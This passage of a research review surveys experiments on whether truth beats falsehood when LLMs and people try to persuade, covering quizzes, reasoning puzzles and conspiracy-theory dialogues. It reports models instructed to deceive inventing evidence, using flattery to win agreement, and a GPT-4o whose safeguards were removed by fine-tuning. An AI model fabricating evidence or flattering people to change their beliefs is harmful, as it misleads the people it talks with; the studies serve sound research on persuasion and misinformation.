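Overall, the techniques lowered agreement with true claims by 0.15 points and had no clear effect on agreement with false ones. Insults and conversation-stoppers put readers off whichever side used them. Someone defending a true claim would have done best to state it plainly.

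The effects are small, and length may explain part of them, because statements with a technique averaged 65 words and neutral ones 42. Some of the true and false labels are also debatable. For example, the researchers counted as false the claim that emissions cannot fall far enough without a significant impact on the economy, though this is partly a forecast.

Only appeals to authority and the black-and-white fallacy clearly raised agreement with false claims. Appeals to authority helped false claims most, but narrowed the lead of true claims only from 1.27 points to 1.03. They may have done nothing for the true claims because most readers already knew that climate scientists accept them. Renowned scientists' support for a false claim would be news to readers, who could find out that it was invented only by looking up what those scientists think.

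## Does truth win in one-to-one conversations about questions with known answers?

In a conversation, unlike with a static message, people can ask the persuader for evidence. This might favour truth, because an honest persuader has real evidence to offer, or falsehood, because a dishonest one can invent whatever evidence the listener asks for. This is easiest to test on questions with known answers, because researchers can count how many people each side moved towards or away from the right answer. Liu and colleagues did this with a quiz, and Jones and colleagues did it with reasoning puzzles and general-knowledge questions. In both studies, the persuaders could adapt to people's replies but had no personal profiles of them.

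### A quiz with a persuader

In February 2025, Liu and colleagues recruited 1,242 Americans as quiz takers or persuaders. Some quiz takers had a human persuader, others had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an LLM from Anthropic, and a third group took the quiz alone. The most accurate quiz takers and the most persuasive human persuaders each earned a £10 bonus, twice the basic fee. Quiz takers knew that the advice might or might not be helpful. They had up to three minutes per question, and they and their persuader each had to send at least two messages.

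Some questions were trivia, such as whether Charles Darwin made his scientific voyage on the *Beagle*. Others paired a real answer with an invented one, such as whether the Incas or the "Shiamesh" lacked a written language. The rest were forecasts, such as whether the American stock market would be higher in two weeks. Persuaders knew the right answers to the first two kinds, but for the forecasts they saw only the recent trend.

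The transcripts show how a conversation can help a liar. Claude told one quiz taker that "Luther" was the first name of the man who began the German Reformation. When the quiz taker asked which documents showed this, Claude cited a monastery register in Erfurt and some early letters. A human persuader told someone else that Darwin had sailed on the *Terrier* and, when this person disagreed, claimed to have read all of Darwin's letters to the captain. The writer of a static message would have had to guess that the reader would want such evidence.

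Accuracy rose from the baseline of 70.2% to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answers, and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong ones. Each cell below gives the result for truth first, then for falsehood.

| Persuader | Agreement rate | Shift from baseline | Share moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% / 45.7% | +12.2 / −15.1 points | 41% / 22% |
| People | 85.1% / 35.4% | +7.8 / −7.8 points | 26% / 11% |
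| DeepSeek v3 | 91.9% / 34.7% | +8.3 / −17.5 points | 34% / 23% |

The last row comes from a follow-up with an LLM from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The follow-up replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories, and people who took this version on their own got 75.3% right. DeepSeek's agreement rates cover only the trivia and the questions with an invented option.

### Opposite headlines from the same data

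One could cite Claude's agreement rates to claim that an AI is nearly twice as persuasive when it tells the truth, or cite its shifts from baseline to claim that a lying AI does more harm than an honest one does good.

The first headline mostly reflects what people already knew. A persuader who said nothing would have scored about 70% when assigned the truth and 30% when assigned the falsehood, a lead of 40 points. Claude's lead was 43 points. (The comparison is approximate, because for forecasts the researchers counted agreement with the recent trend, whereas accuracy depended on what happened later.)

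The second headline has the opposite problem, because the high baseline left honest advice less room to raise accuracy. It also depends on which questions the researchers include. In a planned check, they dropped the twelve questions that more than 90% of people got right on their own. On the remaining questions, Claude's honest advice raised accuracy by 15.3 points and its deceptive advice lowered it by 10.9. Honest advice therefore also had the larger effect when measured as a shift from baseline, although Claude's arguments had not changed.

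If we instead drop the forecasts, only questions whose answers were known at the time remain. On these, Claude's honest advice raised accuracy by about 14 points and its deceptive advice lowered it by about 19. Honest advice brought accuracy to 94%, which implies that people answered about 80% correctly without advice. By that estimate, honest advice corrected about 14 of every 20 people who would have been wrong, while deceptive advice misled only about 19 of every 80 who would have been right.

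Truth has the advantage in the share moved in every version of the data, but the problem with guessers remains. One question asked whether the first person on the moon was Neil Armstrong or "Lassie Armstrong". Nearly everyone who picks Neil knows the answer, while someone who picks Lassie is probably guessing.

Knowledge protected quiz takers less than one might expect. If every question came up about equally often, the agreement rates with and without the twelve easy questions imply that Claude got roughly 30% of quiz takers to answer those questions wrongly. Without Claude, fewer than 10% got them wrong.

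Claude was also more persuasive than people, whichever side it argued. Its messages were longer, at about 70 words per conversation compared with 14 for people, and it used more words that express total certainty, such as "absolutely" and "completely". In an analysis the researchers had not specified in advance, these words statistically accounted for part of Claude's lead over people. If confident wording is persuasive, it gives truth no particular advantage, because anyone can use it to support a false statement.

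### When everyone starts out disagreeing

Truth had no head start on the last of the five questions that Jones and colleagues used, because the advisor always opposed the participant's own answer. The questions came from physics, logic, probability and general knowledge. One asked whether a bathtub full to the brim will overflow when a block of ice floating in it melts. (It won't.)

In the first experiment, 120 American undergraduates chatted with GPT-4.5, an LLM from OpenAI. It was allowed to lie and instructed to respond directly to each participant's questions and concerns instead of repeating its first points. It could also refer back to earlier conversations with the same person. But its messages were limited to 300 characters and the average conversation lasted just over a minute, so it had few chances to adapt.

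The researchers had predicted that the LLM would persuade better when it argued for the truth. On the final question, participants agreed with it 76% of the time when it argued for the truth and 82% when it argued for a falsehood, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Participants were right 51% of the time before the conversation and 47% afterwards. The second experiment also found no truth advantage on the final question.

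This was a hard test for truth, because the final question was one of those the participant felt least sure about. In the first experiment, average confidence rose from 21% before the conversation to 76% after it. On the first question, participants started out about 90% confident on average. Across the first questions from the first two experiments, the LLM won agreement 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 57% of the time when it argued for a falsehood.

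They then pooled all four experiments, keeping only first and final questions, where the advisor's past record could not give the answer away.

| Conversations | Average initial confidence | Agreement when arguing for truth | Agreement when arguing for falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM, first question | 90% | 82% | 60% |
| LLM, final question | 47% | 81% | 78% |
| LLM, both | 65% | 81% | 71% |

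Arguments for the truth did equally well on both questions, so the difference came from the falsehoods, which succeeded much more often when people were unsure. The earlier estimates of the truth's advantage, about 1 point at 50% confidence and 17 points at 90%, come from a statistical model of the same 677 conversations.

These pooled results are all exploratory, so they are less secure than results from a test the researchers had committed to beforehand. The order of the conversations could also have produced part of the pattern, because most of the low-confidence ones came at the end of a session and many of the high-confidence ones came at the start. The link with confidence also appears among first questions alone, which makes an order effect less likely, but among final questions alone the link is too weak to be sure of.

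The fourth experiment was a better test. This time the researchers chose final questions on which people were about 90% confident, and predicted a truth advantage before collecting the data. They found one when they combined the results for human and LLM advisors. This supports the idea that truth does better with confident listeners, although the experiment included no unsure listeners for comparison.

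Confidence was still a poor guide to whether someone knew the answer. Participants gave 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong. Participants who said they had studied physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade on those subjects. Those who disliked effortful thinking were somewhat easier to persuade, which suggests that willingness to work through the advisor's argument protected people more than having studied the subject.

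### Human and AI advisors

In the fourth experiment, the advisor was either another participant or GPT-5, a later OpenAI model. The researchers paired American adults online and told the human advisors which answer to defend, regardless of what they believed. On the final question, people agreed with human advisors 65% of the time when the advisor defended the truth and 33% of the time when the advisor defended a falsehood. For GPT-5, the rates were 78% and 63%.

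The 32-point gap for people was statistically significant, and the 15-point gap for GPT-5 narrowly missed significance. But the difference between the two gaps was well within the range of chance, so these results don't show that truth has an advantage only when people argue. With only 263 final conversations, the experiment was too small to determine whether truth's advantage is smaller for LLMs.

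GPT-5 was more persuasive than people when arguing for both true and false answers, but participants were less accurate after talking to it than after talking to a person. Half the participants were right at the start. If about half the assignments were to argue for the true answer, GPT-5's success rates imply that 58% were right after talking to it, compared with 66% after talking to a person. GPT-5 corrected more mistakes than people did, but this was outweighed by the additional mistakes it introduced.

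One possible reason is that people are bad at arguing for things they know are false. Another is that a strong persuader can make any case sound good. Jones and colleagues point to work on AI debate by Khan and colleagues, who found that truth's advantage shrank as persuaders without an opponent became stronger. If that holds generally, results from these models may overstate truth's advantage today. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than even professional canvassers and world championship debaters. That comparison does not show whether the extra skill helps truth or falsehood more.

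The human advisors won despite making false statements in 35% of the conversations where they defended a true answer, compared with 5% for GPT-5. Some claimed, for example, that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Defending the true answer seems to have helped them even when the claims they made to support it were false.

Their truth advantage was also much larger than the 4 points that Gneezy and Serra-Garcia found for one-way videos. A live listener can ask follow-up questions, which may make lying harder. But the video viewers judged news stories, which they could not check by reasoning, so the difference may come from the subject matter instead.

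### What the advisors did with true and false answers

Jones and colleagues had an LLM label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations, after comparing its labels with those of two human raters. LLM advisors used mathematics and appealed to scientific principles more often when defending true answers. When defending false ones, they more often acknowledged the participant's point before arguing against it.

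The advisors also made false statements in 94% of the conversations where they defended a falsehood. This figure is less informative than it seems, because the labelling instructions counted a restatement of the wrong answer as a false statement. It is more informative that advisors misled people without also saying something false in only 1.4% of all conversations. These experiments therefore mainly tested truth against outright falsehood, and they provide little evidence about persuaders who build a false case from carefully selected facts.

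Of the LLM's tactics, flattery was most clearly associated with success. After adjusting for its other tactics, the odds of winning agreement were about 1.8 times as high when the LLM praised the participant. Praise in the LLM's first message also predicted success, which suggests that it was not just flattering people who had already begun to agree. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so they could not establish that it changed anyone's mind. If flattery does persuade people, it could work equally well for right and wrong answers.

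Truth had the advantage on most questions, but not all. For example, advisors had more trouble persuading people that 0.999..., with the nines repeating forever, equals 1 than that it doesn't. The true answer looks wrong, and the correct argument is harder to follow than the intuition that the number falls slightly short of 1.

A puzzle about a sourdough starter was at the other extreme. The starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, and participants had to say when the jar was half full. The answer is day 9, because the starter doubles once more on the last day. GPT-4.5 conceded in 54% of the conversations where it had to argue for day 5, and this puzzle accounted for almost half of all the LLM concessions. Participants could check the answer in one step, and any explanation of how doubling works pointed to the correct answer.

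When everyone started out disagreeing, the LLMs won agreement 71% of the time if they kept to their side and 8% if they conceded. Nearly all the concessions came from LLMs defending falsehoods, so they could explain some of truth's advantage. But only 12 of the 677 pooled conversations included a concession, and excluding those reduced the advantage only from 10 points to 8.

Leaving out concessions probably understates truth's advantage. An LLM may concede because the participant has found the flaw in its argument, which is one way truth is supposed to win. If the LLM had kept arguing, it might have lost anyway.

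This source of advantage may be disappearing as models get better at following instructions. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations. GPT-4.5 had conceded in 4.6% of the conversations where it defended a falsehood, even counting only the questions that remained after the researchers dropped the sourdough puzzle and some other difficult ones. The 15-point gap for GPT-5 therefore cannot come from concessions, although some of it could come from less obvious failures to argue for the assigned answer.

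### Did conversation itself help truth?

In the third experiment, truth had a large advantage in conversation but none when the advisor gave only a hint without reasons. This exploratory comparison suggests that truth has an advantage only when the advisor argues for it.

Comparing a conversation with a hint doesn't show that adapting to the listener helps truth, because a conversation also contains reasons, whether or not they change in response to what the listener says. Students in Trouche and colleagues' experiment changed their minds far more often for right answers after reading a fixed argument, so reasons alone can be enough. To measure what adaptation adds, researchers would need to compare a conversation with a written argument of similar quality, for both true and false answers.

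False claims were more persuasive in conversation than as hints. On the final question of this experiment, the advisor always argued against the correct answer that the participant was most confident in (95% on average). False hints changed 17% of these answers, and conversations changed 42%. Even if conversation increases truth's advantage, it can leave a confident person more likely to believe something false than a hint would.

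### Do people learn to distrust a liar?

Truth could also win over time if people notice bad advice and stop following the advisor who gives it. Jones and colleagues tested this by having some advisors argue for the right answer on each of the first four questions and others for the wrong one. The researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation in some conditions but not others. The table shows how often people agreed with LLM advisors on the fifth question.

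| Fifth question | Correct answers revealed? | Advisor right four times | Advisor wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the participant was confidently right about | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the participant was confidently right about | No | 38% | 48% |

When participants saw the correct answers, they relied much less on an advisor who had been wrong, but without the answers they relied on a consistently wrong advisor about as much as on a consistently right one. The 10-point difference in the last row could be due to chance. The researchers had planned these comparisons in advance, and the result contradicted their prediction that people would notice some of the bad advice without help. In the third experiment, shown in the bottom two rows, they also randomly chose who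 saw the correct answers.

Feedback worked imperfectly even under these favourable conditions. Participants who had just seen an advisor give four wrong answers in a row still followed it 61% of the time when they were unsure. They recognised that it was often wrong, but thought it was about as likely to have made mistakes as to have been instructed to mislead them. People who mistake an advisor's dishonesty for error may keep asking it for help on other subjects.

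In the second experiment, participants without feedback rated the consistently right advisor as making fewer incorrect statements, 3.0 against 4.0 for the other advisor on a seven-point scale. They had also resisted false answers more than true ones during the first four questions. But on the fifth question they followed both advisors equally often. Someone can reject a false claim without concluding that the person or LLM who made it is unreliable.

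The quiz experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest the opposite. Participants learned the correct answers only at the end, yet their agreement with Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points per question, or roughly 14 points over the ten questions. Their agreement with its right answers did not clearly decline. Results for DeepSeek were similar, but agreement with human persuaders did not fall for either right or wrong answers.

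This analysis was exploratory, but a second one suggests that the quiz takers were reacting to lies they had caught. The researchers looked at people who stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it. Overall agreement with Claude was 72.6% before this happened and 60.5% afterwards. The same drop did not appear with human persuaders, as it should have if people who resist a lie were just more sceptical to begin with.

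Several differences between the experiments could explain why only the quiz takers became warier. They had money at stake and answered twice as many questions. They also knew more of the answers, which makes lies easier to catch. On their own, people got about 70% of the quiz questions right, but only 49% of the questions in Jones and colleagues' first two experiments.

The design of the reasoning experiments made it even harder to notice that an advisor was wrong. Over the first four questions, every advisor agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice. The consistently right advisor agreed with the participant's two right answers, and the consistently wrong advisor with the two wrong ones. Since participants felt confident about all four answers, both advisors would have seemed right half the time.

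## Does truth win when an AI answers a person's own reasons for a belief?

People usually have reasons for a false belief, and those reasons differ from person to person. One person who doubts that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone in killing President Kennedy may be thinking of the path of a bullet, while another may be thinking of the nightclub owner who shot Oswald two days later. A rebuttal written for everyone may address neither reason. In belief tailoring, an LLM can ask for a person's reasons first and then answer them. But an LLM arguing for a falsehood can also use those reasons to identify what the person is already inclined to believe and reinforce it.

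### Talking believers out of conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested the honest use of belief tailoring. The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's LLM GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one sentence, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers dropped anyone who rated it below 50.

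The LLM then received the participant's description, reasons and rating, with an instruction to argue against the theory. The participant's statement opened the conversation, so the LLM's first message was a reply to it. The two exchanged three rounds of messages over about eight minutes. A control group talked to the LLM about something else, such as whether cats are better than dogs.

Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. Belief had not significantly recovered when the researchers followed up with participants from the first experiment ten days and two months later. Even if everyone who skipped the follow-up had returned to their original belief, the effect would have been 12.7 points.

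Those figures come from the original publication, which contained errors. In June 2026, *Science* attached Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* to the paper, which explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data with slightly different samples (748 and 1,346 people). They still report that belief fell by about 20% and that the effect lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

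Every argument in these experiments was tailored and nearly every one was for the true side, so the experiments did not vary tailoring or truth by design. The exceptions were the 1.2% of cases in which the participant happened to name a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control experiments. Arguing against these did not reduce belief, and the effect differed from that for the other theories by about 21 points. This difference suggests a large truth advantage, but it is based on very few people. The LLM also seems to have stuck to the facts, since a professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims as true. An LLM that won't invent evidence has few arguments against a well-documented conspiracy, so we can't infer much from this result about how persuasive a lying LLM would have been.

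### Did the facts do the work, or the messenger?

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2025), in *Just the facts*, ran eight versions of the debunking conversation with 1,297 people. The effect persisted when they told participants that the AI was trying to change their minds, when they asked participants to debate the AI, when the AI kept its messages concise, and when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. It disappeared only when the AI had to persuade people without counterevidence, so a patient, attentive conversation was not enough by itself.

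In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were chatting with an AI and others that they were chatting with an expert. All of them were chatting with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, with no significant difference between the labels. Having the LLM write in a more human style made no difference either.

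Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) found a different result for conspiracy theories about COVID-19 in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. Belief fell by about 7 points when they presented the chatbot as an AI and by about 13 when they presented it as a person, such as a journalist or a communication student. Participants saw the supposed person as more neutral, which statistically accounted for much of the difference. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human. If those people were also harder to persuade, excluding them exaggerated the benefit of the human label, although they resembled the remaining participants in initial belief, age and education.

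Ballot and colleagues suggest that the source may matter more for health, where people have more at stake, and that people may have grown warier of chatbots since the earlier study. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) found that an LLM correcting economic misconceptions was less persuasive to participants who had reason to suspect it of political bias. But facts can still weaken beliefs tied to identity. *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* reports that, in an experiment with 1,224 believers, factual conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet substantially reduced belief.

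These follow-ups support the idea that people respond to evidence about their particular reasons. That favours truth only if people respond less to invented evidence. In all of these experiments, the LLM argued against the questionable belief.

### The same theories, argued both ways

In four 2026 studies with a total of 3,996 Americans, Costello and colleagues had an LLM argue for or against a theory that each participant was unsure about. Participants first explained why they partly believed the theory and why they partly doubted it. An LLM checked that the explanation showed real ambivalence, and the researchers kept only people who rated their belief between 25 and 75, so that everyone's belief had room to rise or fall.

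As in 2024, the conversation opened with the participant's description. In three of the four studies, the instructions told the LLM to act as a confident expert and make the most compelling case it could, and allowed it to invent evidence. The instructions for the two sides differed only in the conclusion to argue for.

In Study 1, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards they had removed by further training. Average belief started at 55. It rose by 13.6 points when the LLM argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against. The difference in size between these two changes was well within the range of chance. Study 2 used the standard GPT-4o, and its safeguards made almost no difference. It tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was supposed to. Belief rose by 11.9 points when the LLM argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 points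 when it argued against.

One participant in Study 2 was unsure whether the government spreads "chemtrails", chemicals supposedly hidden in aircraft exhaust, to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o told them it does and supplied fabricated evidence. The participant's belief rose from 49 to 99, and by the end of the conversation they said people needed to stand up to those in power.

If the LLM had argued for each side equally often, Study 1's conversations would have left average belief in these mostly false theories about 1 point higher than before. Truth does no better after adjusting for how far people could move, as the share moved does for yes-or-no answers. From a starting belief of 55, promotion covered 30% of the distance to complete belief, while debunking covered 22% of the distance to complete disbelief. Both results fit Jones and colleagues' finding that, on reasoning questions,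 truth had almost no advantage among people who were about 50% confident.

Participants in Study 1 also rated the promoter's arguments as stronger than the debunker's (4.11 against 3.84 on a five-point scale) and its manner as more collaborative, though they thought the two LLMs were about equally unbiased. Costello and colleagues point out that participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the promoter affirmed their judgement while the debunker challenged it. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after promotion. This could matter later, because across the four studies people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction.

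### Equal averages, different people

In Study 1, debunking moved 16% of participants by at least 40 points, while promotion moved only 7% that far. Promotion produced more small changes, which made up for this difference in the average.

For example, suppose debunking moves 16 people out of 100 by 50 points and the other 84 by 5 points, for an average of 12.2, while promotion moves 7 people by 50 points and the other 93 by 11 points, for an average of 13.7. Debunking would then have persuaded some people to abandon the theory, while promotion would mostly have persuaded people that it might be true.

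This may be a real truth advantage for large changes of mind, and Costello and colleagues found the same pattern in the later studies. We would expect this pattern if true arguments are sometimes conclusive. Someone who believes a theory because of a single striking claim may drop it entirely on learning that the claim is false, whereas one more piece of suggestive evidence rarely proves a conspiracy.

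Part of the difference could come from the scale, however, because only people who started at 60 or below could rise by 40 points, and only those who started at 40 or above could fall by that much. The average start was 55, so more people probably had room for a large fall than for a large rise. In Study 1, the researchers also decided to make this comparison only after seeing the data.

### How well do conspiracy theories represent false claims?

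Unlike other false claims, conspiracy theories involve secrets, so a persuader can explain away missing evidence and a listener has trouble checking the rest. They also tend to make better stories than the official account. These features may explain why arguments promoting them did well. If so, truth could do better against an ordinary error, such as a wrong date or a mistaken belief about nutrition.

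Other features work in the opposite direction. Many people know that conspiracy theories are not considered respectable, which could help the debunker even when a theory is true. To separate truth from these features, an experiment would need to have the LLM deny many real conspiracies, far more than the few that turned up by accident in 2024.

The kind of claim seems to matter. When participants had no conspiracy theory to offer, Boissin and colleagues asked them for another belief that experts would reject. Debunking reduced these beliefs by 5 points, half the reduction for conspiracy beliefs. The people who offered the two kinds of belief may have differed, so the comparison is loose.

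An average across the theories in the 2026 studies may not apply closely to any one of them. The gap between the effects of promoting and debunking a theory was about 39 points for the theory that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job, but about 18 for a cover-up at Area 51, an American military base popularly linked to aliens. The topics also included the hypothesis that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which is much harder to call false than the claim that the moon landing was faked.

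### Telling the AI to use only the truth

Study 3 repeated Study 2 with one change to the instructions. The researchers no longer allowed the LLM to invent evidence and told it that it "MUST always use accurate and truthful arguments". The LLM still had to argue for whichever side it was assigned, aiming to be both accurate and persuasive.

To find out whether the LLM followed its instructions, the researchers used other LLMs to split its messages into separate claims, pick out those concrete enough to check, and label which side each one supported. Perplexity's Sonar Pro, an LLM that searches the web, then scored each claim from 0 (false) to 100 (true). The researchers counted claims that scored below 40 as false. They used the same procedure for the first two studies.

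| LLM | Change in belief when arguing for / against the theory | False claims when arguing for / against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards (Study 1) | +13.6 / −12.1 | 26.5% / 11.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o (Study 2) | +11.9 / −12.9 | 22.8% / 4.5% |
| Truth-constrained GPT-4o (Study 3) | +4.6 / −11.0 | 5.9% / 4.0% |

Promotion lost almost two-thirds of its effect, while debunking lost little or nothing. With the constraint, truth had an advantage of more than 6 points. This advantage came from restricting the persuader, since nothing suggests that these listeners were better at spotting lies than those in Study 2.

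The constraint worked partly by making the LLM change sides. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it did not really try, and often argued against the theory while presenting accurate information. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. Since the average change was still +4.6 points, belief must have risen by about 8 points in the rest. Promotion raised belief by 7 points less in Study 3 than in Study 2. Roughly 3 of those points came from conversations where the LLM changed sides or gave up, and 4 from weaker persuasion where it did as instructed. On this rough calculation, the weaker persuasion mattered at least as much as the changes of side, although Costello and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the latter.

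When they compared only conversations in which the LLM would have followed either instruction, truth's advantage shrank to 3 points and was barely statistically significant. They had not preregistered Study 3 separately, and its participants were about ten years younger on average than those in Study 2, so comparisons between the two studies call for some caution. But the contrast between promotion and debunking within Study 3 comes from random assignment, and age did not predict how easily people changed their minds.

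A persuader who makes only true statements could still create a false impression, as Allen and colleagues' selected facts did. Costello and colleagues call this paltering.

It is less clear why the constraint then weakened promotion so much. Even in Studies 1 and 2, most of what the promoter said was accurate. In the most accurate quarter of promoting conversations in those studies, belief still rose by 10.7 and 11.5 points, almost as much as in the average conversation. In the most accurate quarter in Study 3, it rose by only 5.1 points. So accuracy alone doesn't seem to explain the drop. Perhaps a few well-placed fabrications made otherwise accurate conversations persuasive. The instruction may also have made the LLM more hesitant, so that it added context that someone skilled at misleading people with true statements would leave out.

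### Four newer models

Study 4 randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four leading models of the time. The models had their developers' usual safeguards and explicit permission to invent evidence, and three of them mostly followed their instructions.

| LLM | Belief when arguing for the theory | Belief when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
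| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

On average, these three newer models moved belief by about 20 points in each direction, compared with about 12 for GPT-4o, and they wrote at least twice as much per conversation. Truth had no overall advantage. Claude was more persuasive when arguing for the falsehood and Gemini when arguing for the truth, so which side seems to have the advantage can depend on the model. A larger share of false claims did not go with a larger increase in belief, since Claude made the smallest share of false claims and raised belief the most, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

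The fourth model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, tried to promote the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was told to. It argued against the theory in most of the others and refused in about 16%. As a result, belief fell by 14 points among people assigned to hear the case *for* the conspiracy, and only 3.6% of the model's claims in those conversations were false. Much as in Study 3, truth won because the model mostly declined to make false claims.

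A capable model can therefore be hard to use for promoting conspiracies and still be able to debunk them. But this depends on the developer, because the other three companies' models had no comparable restraint. It also depends on users being unable to remove the restraint, which the researchers removed from GPT-4o in Study 1. We can learn almost nothing from GPT-5.2's results about how people would respond if it did lie.

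### Can a correction undo the damage?

The researchers did not want participants to leave with false beliefs, so they gave a correction to everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy. These participants first read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information. They then talked to a new GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and the first LLM's instructions and rebutted the first LLM's false claims one by one.

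In Study 1, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In Study 2, it fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below its starting level. The participant who had become almost certain about chemtrails ended at 10. In Study 4, participants who had heard the case against the theory also received a correction, and the effect of the debunking remained, so a correction did not simply push people back from whatever they had just heard.

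This is encouraging, since beliefs an LLM has just created seem to give way to better evidence. But participants who heard the falsehood and then the correction ended up more sympathetic to the theory than those who heard only the debunking. In Study 1, the first group finished at about 49 and the second at about 43.

The conditions for correction were also unusually good. The corrections came within minutes, and the new LLM had the exact claims it needed to rebut. Participants had just learned that the first LLM might have deceived them, which could have lowered their belief before the second conversation began. Some may also have lowered their ratings to avoid looking gullible. Outside an experiment, someone misled in a private chat may never hear a correction, and anyone who wants to correct them is unlikely to have the transcript. Paltering would be even harder to correct this way because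 its individual claims are true, which leaves little to rebut.

### What people would say in public

In Study 4, participants also wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. Five LLMs scored whether each post supported or opposed the theory, without being told which argument its writer had heard.

Truth had a clear advantage here. After debunking, the share of participants who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish one opposing it rose by 22.2 points. After promotion, the share who would publish a supporting post rose by less than 9 points with Claude or Grok, narrowly missing statistical significance, and did not clearly change with Gemini. That share fell by 20.8 points with GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theory despite being told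 to promote it. Even among conversations where the LLM followed its instructions, debunking changed participants' posting choices about three times as much as promotion did.

The advantage was just as large among people whose belief had not moved towards the LLM's side, so differences in belief do not explain it. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public, because sharing something false can damage their reputation. Someone may come to think a theory is 70% likely and still not want to defend it in front of friends.

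The posts were hypothetical, and people may be bolder on a real platform, especially if their friends share their suspicions. But if the result holds outside the experiment, truth could have an advantage in public discussion even when it has none in private conversation, because people who had privately accepted a falsehood would be less willing to pass it on. That would partly support Mill's trust in public argument.

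### The missing untailored arguments

No group in the 2026 studies heard untailored arguments, so the studies cannot show whether tailoring changed truth's advantage. Researchers have compared two kinds of tailoring in dialogues about election fraud, but the 2026 studies used only one.

The near-tie in Study 1 could have arisen in very different ways. If a fixed text would also have moved belief by about 12 points in either direction, tailoring would have added almost nothing, and truth would have had no advantage to lose. If a fixed text would have moved belief by 10 points toward the truth but only 4 toward the falsehood, tailoring would have added 2 points for the truth and almost 10 for the falsehood, which would have erased truth's 6-point advantage. If those fixed-text figures were reversed, tailoring would instead have removed a disadvantage for truth.

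Tailoring may help a liar more than an honest persuader, since a liar can invent evidence to fit each person's reasons. This could partly explain why promotion became so much less persuasive under the truth constraint, but the constraint would also weaken an untailored lie.

Researchers could test this by giving some participants arguments written for someone else who named the same theory. These arguments would match the tailored ones in length, style and number of facts, and differ only in whose reasons they answered. With true and false versions of both, the experiment would directly measure whether tailoring changes truth's persuasive advantage.

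## How much does tailoring add, and what do stronger methods of persuasion cost in accuracy?

Most experiments on tailoring use political opinions or consumer products, where no answer is true or false, so they cannot measure truth's advantage. They do show how much more persuasive tailoring makes arguments in general. If that effect is small, tailoring is less likely to change whether the true or the false side wins. The largest of these experiments also checked the accuracy of what the LLMs said, which shows how accurate their claims are when they are built to be as persuasive as possible.

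### GPT-4 with a profile

The best-known figure comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued for an assigned side against another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents had a profile of the participant that listed gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate, which lasted about ten minutes.

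The odds of greater agreement with the opponent were 81.2% higher when people debated GPT-4 with access to their profile than when they debated another person without it. Odds are the chance of something happening divided by the chance of it not happening, so this does not mean that 81% more people changed their minds. If the odds start at 1 (a 50% chance), an 81% rise takes them to 1.81 (a 64% chance). In a simpler analysis, the difference was 0.36 points on the five-point scale.

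This comparison changes both the opponent and the profile. Measuring what the profile added requires comparing GPT-4 with and without one. The profile raised the odds by 48.7%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the difference could be due to chance. The original article reported it as statistically significant, with a *P* value of 0.04. In September 2026, Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* attributed that value to a calculation error and corrected it to 0.07. Human debaters did slightly worse with a profile than without one, though that difference could also be due to chance.

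A larger experiment, reported in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), found no benefit from tailoring. It included 8,587 Americans. All except a control group read one message of about 200 words, which GPT-4 wrote on the spot about one of four issues, such as sanctions on China. Some messages were generic. Others drew on up to nine facts about the reader, such as age, religion and party, which GPT-4 was not allowed to mention directly. A third set used facts that did not match the reader.

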